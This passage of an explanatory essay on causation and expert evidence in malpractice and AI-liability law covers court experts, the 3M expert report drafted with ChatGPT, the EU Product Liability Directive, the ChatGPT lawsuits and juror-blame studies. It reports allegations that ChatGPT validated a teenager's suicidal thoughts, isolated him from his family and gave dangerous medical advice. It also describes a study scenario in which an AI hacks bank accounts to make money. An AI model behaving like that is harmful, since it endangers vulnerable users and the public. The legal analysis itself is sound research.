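Courts in many countries appoint their own expert. Treglia, Pallocci and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Liability*, examined 280 malpractice judgments that the Civil Court of Rome published between January 2018 and February 2019. The judges appointed an expert in 260 of the cases (93%). They accepted the expert's conclusions fully in 241 of those 260 cases (92.7%) and partly in 3.5%, and rejected them in 3.8%.

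A court-appointed expert has no client to please, which removes one cause of disagreement. But experts without clients still disagree widely, as the doctors in Forster's study did. Whether most patients won or lost would depend on how often the appointed expert blamed medical care, and the judgments would look equally well supported either way.

If a court chose one of the missed-lump examiners at random and followed that examiner's opinion, the family would have a one-in-three chance of receiving $1,000,000 and a two-in-three chance of receiving nothing. People reading the judgment would not learn that choosing another competent examiner would have changed the result. Using a single court expert therefore hides disagreement more than it resolves it. Judges in Rome may have accepted experts' opinions so often because the experts were nearly always right, or because the judges had no good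 way of telling when the experts were wrong.

A second appraisal can help show which expert is right. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the characteristics and risk factors affecting the judgment results*, studied 3,172 Chinese medical disputes that reached an appeal or retrial in 2018. Experts had appraised 2,503 of them, and about 218 of those (8.71%) had a repeat appraisal. The repeat changed the first opinion in 54.59% of these cases.

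That figure probably overstates how unreliable first opinions are in general, because the courts presumably ordered repeats where something already looked wrong, such as missing evidence or an irregular procedure. A second opinion that differs from the first is also not necessarily better. Still, nobody knows how many of the other 2,285 first opinions a second appraisal would have changed, and the courts adopted 86.10% of all the appraisals in full.

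The appraisers also did not appear in court in 88.85% of the Chinese cases. When they did appear, the finding became harsher or more lenient in roughly one case in ten. Questioning an appraiser costs much less than a new appraisal and lets the parties ask where a figure came from.

*Evaluation of Medical Malpractice in Primary Healthcare* (Taşdemir Sancı, Sancı and Vural, 2026) covers 22 decisions about mistakes in primary care by Turkey's highest court of appeal, the Court of Cassation. Courts had sought a further expert opinion after the first ruling in 59.1% of the cases, and the Court of Cassation reversed 68.2% of the first rulings. The study found no significant link between having an expert opinion and the result, but 22 cases are too few to rule one out. It also cites two earlier Turkish studies of criminal malpractice cases, in which incomplete or contradictory expert reports were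 the most common reason for reversals.

Repeating the work takes time. The Turkish compensation cases lasted an average of 7.6 years from the incident to the final decision, and one lasted 20. A court could save some of that time by appointing two or three experts at the start and having them write separate reports. If it can afford only one, it should at least ask that expert where other competent experts would disagree. English rules already require experts to summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for their own.

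### An expert who asked ChatGPT for the conclusion

How an expert reached an opinion can matter as much as the opinion itself, and AI tools now leave a detailed record of the process. In January 2020, gas leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, Texas, and exploded, killing three people. Victims sued the manufacturer 3M, claiming that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) revealed that the engineer 3M hired to report on the explosion had used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report, and had told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

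Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) describes how this came out. A lawyer for the victims noticed a five-page document, called a "citation overlay", that looked AI-generated. The pre-trial questioning of the engineer, whom 3M had paid $90,000, stopped for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT conversations, which ran to 350 pages. In one, he had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

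3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, but the victims' lawyers called him as a witness. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report, according to Irish Legal News' *US*, though he stood by his credentials. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the victims' lawyers put ChatGPT's share at more than 80%. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

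The conversations must have embarrassed 3M, but they may not have decided the case. An earlier jury had also found for victims of the same explosion, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025), a press release in the National Law Review.

The engineer's instruction was a bigger problem than his choice of software, because a human assistant given the same instruction could have written an equally one-sided report, and the lawyers might never have found out. Courts have accepted more modest uses of AI. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a New York lawsuit over an axe in which the court admitted testimony from an expert who had consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report. By contrast, *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* describes *Kohls*, a Minnesota case in which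 the judge excluded the testimony of an expert who had cited articles made up by an AI tool.

It is not yet clear when an expert has to hand over conversations with a chatbot. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the disclosure of prompts that a historian of science had used to select documents, reasoning that the selection was part of her method. By June, a district judge had suspended the order while considering an objection. Disclosure would be useful in the missed-lump case, because an examiner who asks a chatbot for every study of a tumour may cite some of the same papers as one who asks for studies showing high survival, and only the prompts would show what each had asked for.

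A party could also offer an AI system's opinion without an expert witness. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require such evidence to meet the same conditions as a human expert's testimony (UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafting committee's example, an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for more than three years.

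### When the evidence stays balanced

A judge who has heard all the experts may still not know whom to believe. The House of Lords considered this problem in 1985, in a case about a ship, the *Popi M*, that sank in calm weather. The owners said that a submerged submarine had hit it, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine extremely improbable but the insurers' explanation even less likely, so he found for the owners. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that a judge does not have to choose the less unlikely of two explanations and can instead find that the claimant has not proved the case.

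In the same way, a judge who finds A and C equally persuasive does not have to adopt B's opinion as a compromise. The family loses because it has the burden of proof.

Lawmakers can shift that burden. Treglia and colleagues explain that an Italian patient who sues a hospital must prove that it failed to provide proper care, but the hospital must then show that the cause of the failure was beyond its control. This helps patients establish fault, but it would not help a family whose main difficulty is proving how the tumour would have progressed.

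European courts can also infer a cause from circumstances when the science is unsettled. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court held that national judges could rely on evidence such as the timing of the illness and the lack of a family history, but it did not allow a rule that such facts always prove causation.

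### The EU's new presumptions

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software, including AI systems. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Articles 9 and 10 set out the rules on evidence.

1. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. National law decides how sure the court must be.
2. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and takes trade secrets into account. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. A defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant too.
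3. The court presumes a defect in any of three situations: the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
4. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.
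5. A claimant may still face excessive difficulty after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.
6. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the user in the missed-lump case lived in an EU country that applied these rules. The app's answer on the user's phone and the later diagnosis would probably make the claim plausible. The developer would then have to disclose its logs, system instructions and safeguard records. But the duty covers only evidence at the developer's disposal, so it might not cover a log the developer had already deleted.

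If the records survived, re-running the app with and without the safeguard would give the family good evidence of a defect. Late diagnosis is an obvious result of wrongly calling lumps harmless, so the court might well presume that the defect caused the death. Under the directive's preamble, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, so the developer could argue that too few exist to do so.

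The table applies where the court makes this presumption, a correct answer would have led to prompt treatment, and each side must show that its account is more likely than not true.

| The judge's view of the examiners | Award under the ordinary burden | Award with causation presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Accepts B | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts C | $0 | $0 |
| Cannot choose | $0 | $1,000,000 |

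The presumption changes the result only when the judge cannot choose between A and B. If the judge accepts B's opinion, the developer has rebutted the presumption by showing a 68.75% chance that the delay made no difference. Even if the judge accepts A's opinion, the claim might still fail if the judge also considers doubts about the safeguard, the user and the doctor. The chance that the missing safeguard caused the death was 48% on the earlier figures for those links, so the developer could argue that there was a 52% chance it did not.

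The effect of the presumption for excessively difficult cases depends on what "likely" means. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds nothing in a country where claimants already win by proving that much. It would help more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be personally convinced that the claim is true. Courts could also set the threshold below one half, in which case B's 31.25% might conceivably be enough. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning, the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings, and complicated links between a product and an illness. The family's real difficulty is medical, so the last example is the relevant one.

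EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, claimants there normally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Under the preamble, a software update that substantially modifies a product can count as a new release, so which law applies could also depend on the examiner's record of which version was running.

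The directive does not cover claims based on carelessness, such as a claim that a clinic used an AI tool badly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Under the proposal, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. For the missed-lump family, the presumption would have covered the link between fault and output, which re-runs can already test, but not the link between output and damage, on which examiners A, B and C disagree.

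## Sharing responsibility with the people who acted on the system's output

If a court accepts examiner A's opinion in the missed-lump case, the developer can still point out that, after the app gave its answer, the doctor could have prevented the death by examining the lump, or the user could have done so by keeping the follow-up appointment. Courts occasionally decide that a later act was so extraordinary that the first wrongdoer is no longer responsible. Much more often, they hold everyone responsible and divide the damages.

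### When a later act ends the developer's responsibility

English and American courts mainly ask whether the later act was foreseeable. The defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of act, not its details. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of such an act, the act is no excuse. A builder who leaves the keys in a digger next to a playground can't escape responsibility by saying that a child drove it.

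The developer of a medical app can easily foresee that doctors will rely on the app's reports, since it sends them the reports to use. Even a careless response by the doctor would not usually free the developer from responsibility. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee whose leg was weak from polio tripped on the bank's premises, and a hospital doctor then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal held that the bank was still partly responsible for the amputation, and ordered it to pay 25% of the resulting damages and the hospital 75%.

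The developer would have a better argument if the doctor had formed an independent opinion. American drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the patients' doctors, who then decide what to prescribe. If the app's report told doctors to examine every new lump, the developer could argue that it had warned the user through the doctor in the same way. An examiner should check whether the doctor opened the report. An unopened report cannot have influenced the doctor, although the app's answer may still have influenced the user.

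Misuse of a product rarely ends the maker's responsibility. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse excuses the maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and jurors should regard it as the sole cause of the harm. Developers forbid particular uses of a chatbot because they expect some people to attempt them, so breaking the terms of use would seldom be that extraordinary. Less extreme misuse can still reduce the damages the maker owes.

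Someone else's deliberate crime is more likely to end a defendant's responsibility, unless the defendant had reason to expect it. Several pending lawsuits depend on that exception. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In lawsuits over another shooting, the law firm Edelson PC (2026) alleges that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did nothing when the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. Evidence of what the company knew would therefore be relevant to both foreseeability and fault. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) applies California's substantial factor test to such crimes, but a court would still have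 to decide whether the crime ended the company's responsibility.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that relieved everyone else of responsibility. They now make exceptions, including one for defendants who caused the victim's mental illness. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), an accident at work left an engineer severely depressed, and he took his own life almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer responsible for the death. California's rule is narrower. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a careless defendant is responsible if the mental illness left the victim with an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have held back.

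Courts also make an exception for people who have a duty to prevent suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the police failed to protect a prisoner they knew was at risk. The House of Lords held that his suicide could not end their responsibility, because they had a duty to prevent it. But it halved the damages because he had been of sound mind and shared responsibility for his death.

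It is unclear whether a chatbot's developer has a similar duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man for treatment. A developer could argue that its chatbot is like those counsellors. A bereaved family could reply that it is suing over a product the company designed, not over a failure to rescue someone.

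### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), and paused them until a single judge could take over (*Order Re*). OpenAI supported the request, while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the claimants, confirms that the cases are now together in San Francisco.

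The group has grown quickly, and the litigation could last for years. The group had about two dozen lawsuits at a July hearing, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Claimants filed four more private lawsuits in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect these to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

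The petition for coordination alleges that ChatGPT made people psychologically dependent on it by storing intimate details about them, imitating human empathy, agreeing with them too readily and being available at all hours. All users of the model shared these features, so judges can efficiently handle common questions together, including whether a chatbot can push a vulnerable person towards self-harm (general causation). What caused each death or injury (specific causation) still depends on the individual's history and conversations.

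Neither the February order nor an April 2026 ruling in a federal lawsuit over a murder-suicide contains a finding about causation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal claims to continue alongside a similar state court case because the state case might not resolve them.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix say the states mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety. A state may be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving what caused any particular person's injury, so these cases could succeed without solving the families' main problem.

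### What each side says caused Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC, his parents allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that it systematically isolated him from people he loved. The parents also accuse OpenAI of removing a protection that ended conversations about self-harm.

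OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's answer stated that he had shown several serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he first used ChatGPT. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* adds that the company listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes. A court has yet to decide between the two sides' allegations.

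Earlier risk factors do not by themselves show that he would have died anyway. If the conversations doubled his risk, the probability of causation would be 50% whether his starting risk was one in a million or one in a thousand. The risk factors would support OpenAI's case more if people with his history were already at such high risk that the conversations added little, and the family's case if such people were unusually easy to influence.

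To interpret the number of prompts to seek help, an examiner would also need to know the total number of messages, when the prompts appeared, and whether other replies undermined them. Even if a hundred sound replies reduced the risk, a smaller number of harmful ones could have increased it. It is fairer to compare the whole conversation with what a sound chatbot would have written throughout. If the parents are right about the missing protection, the comparison should be with the same model with that protection in place. Re-runs could show how often that model would have ended such a conversation, but not whether he would then have turned to his family, found another source or stayed silent.

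### Lawsuits over medical advice

Two other lawsuits concern people who wanted help with an illness. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

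OpenAI would struggle to argue that following medical advice is extraordinary. It could still argue that a reasonable person would have consulted a doctor, which might reduce the damages. The harder disputes are likely to be medical. In the pastor's case, which resembles the missed-lump case, examiners would need to estimate when the clot formed, whether a doctor would have found it in time, and how much harm earlier treatment would have prevented. Unlike the user in the missed-lump case, the pastor survived and can testify about what he would have done if the system had given a better answer.

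In the epilepsy case, examiners would compare the risk of death on the reduced dose with the risk on the full dose, which is not zero because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medication. They would also have to establish whether she followed the schedule and what she would otherwise have done. The choice of baseline could decide the case. If she had already decided to give up the drug and would have stopped all at once, a gradual schedule might have been safer than no advice, but it could still have been much more dangerous than a reply that told her to keep taking the drug and see her doctor.

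### How two juries handled mixed causes

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the first trial of the *Social Media Cases* had to consider a claimant whose distress had many possible sources. She was a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

Under the substantial factor test, the jurors did not have to find that the platforms were the only cause of the plaintiff's harm, or even the main one. Her experts described the effects of addictive design. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It also awarded $3 million in punitive damages. The companies disputed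 the verdict.

The jury was dividing fault between two companies, so the 70% does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her distress. The two shares would add up to 100% even if the platforms had caused only a small part of it. Any allowance for her problems at home would have to be in the $3 million itself, and jurors don't explain how they arrive at such a figure.

The federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) had to decide whether Tesla shared responsibility with a driver for a fatal crash. In 2019 George McGee was driving in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed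 control. The claimants argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had allowed them to use it on unsuitable roads.

The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and set compensation at $129 million. Under Florida law, each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share, so Tesla's part was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed.

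The jurors thought the driver was twice as much at fault as Tesla, but they still held the company partly responsible. That fits the rule on foreseeable acts, because a driver who stops paying attention is one of the main dangers the maker of such a system has to plan for. The developer in the missed-lump case could expect a similar result if it blamed only the doctor.

### Who pays when several people are at fault

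Jurors normally divide fault in percentages, which legal rules then convert into money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sets of American rules, one of which deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, a victim who was 10% at fault loses 10% of the damages. In many states, a victim whose share reaches a cut-off of 50% or 51% gets nothing. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few states keep, any fault by the victim defeats the claim.

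When there is more than one defendant, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, who can then try to recover the others' shares. The difference matters most when a defendant is bankrupt, because the victim loses that defendant's share under several liability, while the remaining defendants must cover it under joint and several liability. Some states instead divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault.

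In the missed-lump case, a court must find that the delay caused the death before it divides responsibility. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeal court required proof that a cancer patient would have had a better than even chance of survival with proper care. Only A's figures would meet that requirement.

The court must also find that each person's fault made a difference. Suppose the user's follow-up visit was due after three months, the doctor would have found the cancer then, and A puts the chance of survival with treatment at that point at 65%. The risk of death would then have been 35% instead of 80%:

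(80 − 35) / 80 ≈ 56%

Keeping the appointment would probably have saved the user. If the visit had been due after eight months, when the chance of survival might have been only 25%, the probability that attending would have saved the user would fall to about 6%. Missing the visit would then probably have made no difference, so it should not reduce the damages.

On A's figures, prompt treatment would have had a 75% chance of saving the user, and treatment after three months would have had a 56% chance. These probabilities are not shares of responsibility, and they add up to more than 100% because the same death might have been preventable at both times.

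A court dividing responsibility also has to judge how badly each party behaved. Suppose it finds the developer 50% at fault, the doctor 40% and the user 10%. The developer left out a safeguard, and the app's wrong answer misled both the doctor and the user. The doctor was trained to know that a new lump needs an examination, which would have taken a few minutes. The user missed an appointment, but only after the app had said the lump was harmless. Another court could reasonably give the doctor the largest share, as the judges did in *Webb*, and no calculation could prove it wrong.

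The table shows what the family would receive from damages of $1,000,000. The last column assumes the developer is a small, uninsured company that has gone bankrupt.

| Rule | Everyone can pay | The developer can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion to fault | $900,000 | $800,000 |
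| California's mixture | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

In negligence cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for other losses, such as the loss of a relative's companionship. The doctor's total of $600,000 assumes that $400,000 of the $1 million in damages is financial. The doctor pays $360,000 of the financial damages, which is all but the user's 10%, and $240,000 of the other damages, which is 40%.

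Joint liability protects the family best if the developer cannot pay, but it then makes the doctor, who was 40% at fault, pay $900,000. A doctor or hospital that relies on a new company's app therefore has good reason to ask whether the company is insured.

### What happens to blame that people place on the AI

Jurors may want to put some of the blame on the AI itself, although the law does not allow it. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to each act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide it again.

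Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some blame in at least one case. How much people blamed the AI was at most weakly related to whether they thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
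| One spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) gave the victim or the user some blame that the company could have absorbed. But many of these participants scaled up everyone's share, like the second one in the table. Compared with scaling up every share proportionally, 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted blame away from the company. The 73% measures a problem only if the company ought to answer for everything its AI does.

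Nguyen and colleagues describe legal arguments for that view. If an AI system resembles an employee, its share of the fault should go to the company, as an employee's does. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, jurors put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer jointly liable. California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but jurors may still reach that conclusion on their own.

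In the final stage, participants saw how their percentages would affect the payments. Some learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed a cut-off after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in a group that was not told of one. None of the participants who crossed and gave a reason mentioned the money. One raised a company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it became jointly liable, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the facts.

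Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, and infer that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a company pay. The evidence for that inference is weak. Their estimate for the 51% rule was an increase of 6.8 percentage points in findings that helped the victim, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 1.3 to an increase of 14.9. The proposal also would not help a victim who is assigned the AI's share of the blame, since joint liability does not let victims recover damages for their own share of fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive already provides for joint liability when several businesses are liable for the same damage.

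### What makes people see an AI as the cause

Lay people's judgments of causation depend heavily on who chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with nearly 700 British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. Later versions changed how much the user or the AI decided, or swapped their roles.

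| What happened | AI as cause | Human as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hacking, AI carried it out | 62 | 82 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |
| AI ordered the hacking, human carried it out | 57 | 83 |
| AI asked for money, human chose hacking | about 26 | 92 |

When either the human or the AI ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants saw the human as the main cause in both cases. When only one of them chose the crime, participants saw that one as the main cause, whether human or AI.

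When the human ordered the hacking, participants rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the losses were about as unlikely without the human as without the AI. They were therefore considering more than the but-for test, so a judge who wants jurors to answer only the but-for question needs to ask it explicitly.

The way a case was described also changed the ratings. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either ignored worrying safety tests or never run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, and the user's rating fell while the AI's hardly changed. In the fifth, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same.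 An examiner who draws a detailed diagram of a system's components could unintentionally make its user look less responsible.

These participants read short stories with undisputed facts and never discussed them with other jurors. The stories also involved a deliberate crime, while nobody in the missed-lump case meant any harm. The study by Nguyen and colleagues includes a closer case, in which a user passed an AI's weight-loss plan to a friend with earlier kidney problems. The friend ignored its advice to see a doctor and came to harm. With the AI excluded from the division of fault, participants put an average of 64% on the victim. In a state with a 50% cut-off, a claimant with that share would recover nothing. The missed-lump family should do better, because the app told the user that the lump was harmless instead of advising them to see a doctor.

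## How medical-injury schemes decide causation without a trial

No-fault schemes can pay injured patients without proof of negligence. Officials with medical advisers, or specialist panels, decide most claims from the records. The law behind a scheme usually sets in advance the baseline for comparison and how probable causation must be, so reviewers have less to disagree about than experts in a lawsuit.

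### New Zealand, Denmark and Sweden

New Zealand has covered "treatment injury" since July 2005. The state accident insurer, ACC, requires a clear causal link between the injury and treatment given or directed by a registered health professional (ACC, 2025). The injury must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, so a surgical scar does not count but an accidentally cut nerve can. ACC's staff decide claims with clinical advice. A claimant who disagrees can ask for an independent review and then appeal to the District Court. In the year to June 2025, ACC accepted 17,768 of the 23,838 claims it decided (74.5%), up from 56.8% in the scheme's first year.

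In Denmark, a body called Patienterstatningen decides claims, mostly under a "specialist rule". The patient succeeds if an experienced specialist in the field would have acted differently and would probably have prevented the injury by doing so. The rule also covers late diagnosis. The standard is higher than in negligence law, which compares doctors with a competent colleague, but a claim can succeed without a finding that the doctor was careless. A "reasonableness rule" covers patients who received faultless care but suffered a complication so rare and serious that they should not have to tolerate it. Another rule covers faulty equipment, and might extend to a hospital's diagnostic software.

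Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026) reports that 24.6% of the 15,062 claims decided in 2025, including those over drug side effects, were accepted. Among successful claims about physical care, 2,420 were accepted under the specialist rule, 921 under the reasonableness rule and 18 under the equipment rule. In total, 8,428 claims were refused for "no injury", which presumably also covers harm caused by the illness. The figures therefore do not show how many claims failed on causation.

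A Danish patient can appeal to a ten-member board, which includes a judge, two medical experts and representatives of patients, consumers, health authorities and insurers. The board works only from documents. Since July 2024 its secretariat has been able to decide clear cases alone, for example when its medical consultant agrees with the first assessment. According to Styrelsen for Patientklager's *Årsberetning* (2026), appeals changed 11% of the decisions reviewed in 2025, 152 in the patient's favour and 140 against. Parties can then go to court, and 78 new cases began that year. The 11% does not measure how often independent reviewers would disagree, because whoever decides the appeal has already read the first decision.

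Swedish reviewers also ask whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. Löf, an insurer owned by the country's 21 regions, received about 22,800 claims in 2025 and paid compensation in just over 40% of the cases it decided (Löf, 2026). Patients who disagree can ask a national panel, Patientskadenämnden, for an advisory opinion, or they can sue. Sweden's acceptance rate is well above Denmark's, although the tests are similar. The difference could come from the kinds of injury people report, so it does not prove that Swedish reviewers are more generous.

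All three countries require the causal link to be more likely than not. The missed-lump family would probably have to base its claim on the doctor's failure to examine the lump, since the user obtained the app outside the health service. Danish law sets the baseline as an experienced specialist, who would have examined the lump, so a Danish reviewer would not have to choose between a sound app and a competent nurse. But the reviewer would still have to decide how treatable the tumour was. As in an English court, the family would win on A's figures and receive nothing on B's or C's.

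### France's regional commissions

France has 23 regional commissions for serious medical accidents. A judge chairs each one, and the other members represent patients, health professionals, hospitals, insurers and ONIAM, the national compensation fund. Applying is free and does not require a lawyer. The commission appoints medical experts, then gives an opinion on the causes, the extent of the harm and who should pay.

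If someone was at fault, the commission asks the insurer of the professional, hospital or product maker to make an offer. If nobody was at fault and the accident was abnormal, ONIAM pays. The insurer and ONIAM share the cost when fault and bad luck both contributed. If the app counted as a medical device, a commission could consider its developer as well as the doctor. Under the French rule on lost chances (*perte de chance*), B's opinion could also lead to a partial award. The commission's opinion is not binding, and patients can go to court instead.

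French acceptance rates depend on which claims are counted. ONIAM's *Rapport d'activité 2025* puts favourable opinions at 55%, but this excludes claims that were not serious enough to qualify. As a share of all new claims, favourable opinions fell from the 33% ONIAM reported for 2024 to 25% in 2025. The number the commissions issued also fell, from 1,453 to 1,291.

### The American vaccine programme

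The American vaccine-injury programme settles part of the causal question before anyone files a claim. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), eight court officers called special masters decide the claims. Medical staff in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) review the records, and government lawyers can contest a claim.

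The US vaccine injury programme has an official table of injuries. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) counts 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, each with a period in which the first symptom must appear. For many vaccines, for example, the table lists a shoulder injury that begins within 48 hours of vaccination. If an injury meets the table's requirements, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves that something unrelated probably did.

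For other injuries, the claimant must satisfy a test from a 2005 appeal decision, *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*. It has three parts:

1. a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that it did so in this person
3. suitable timing

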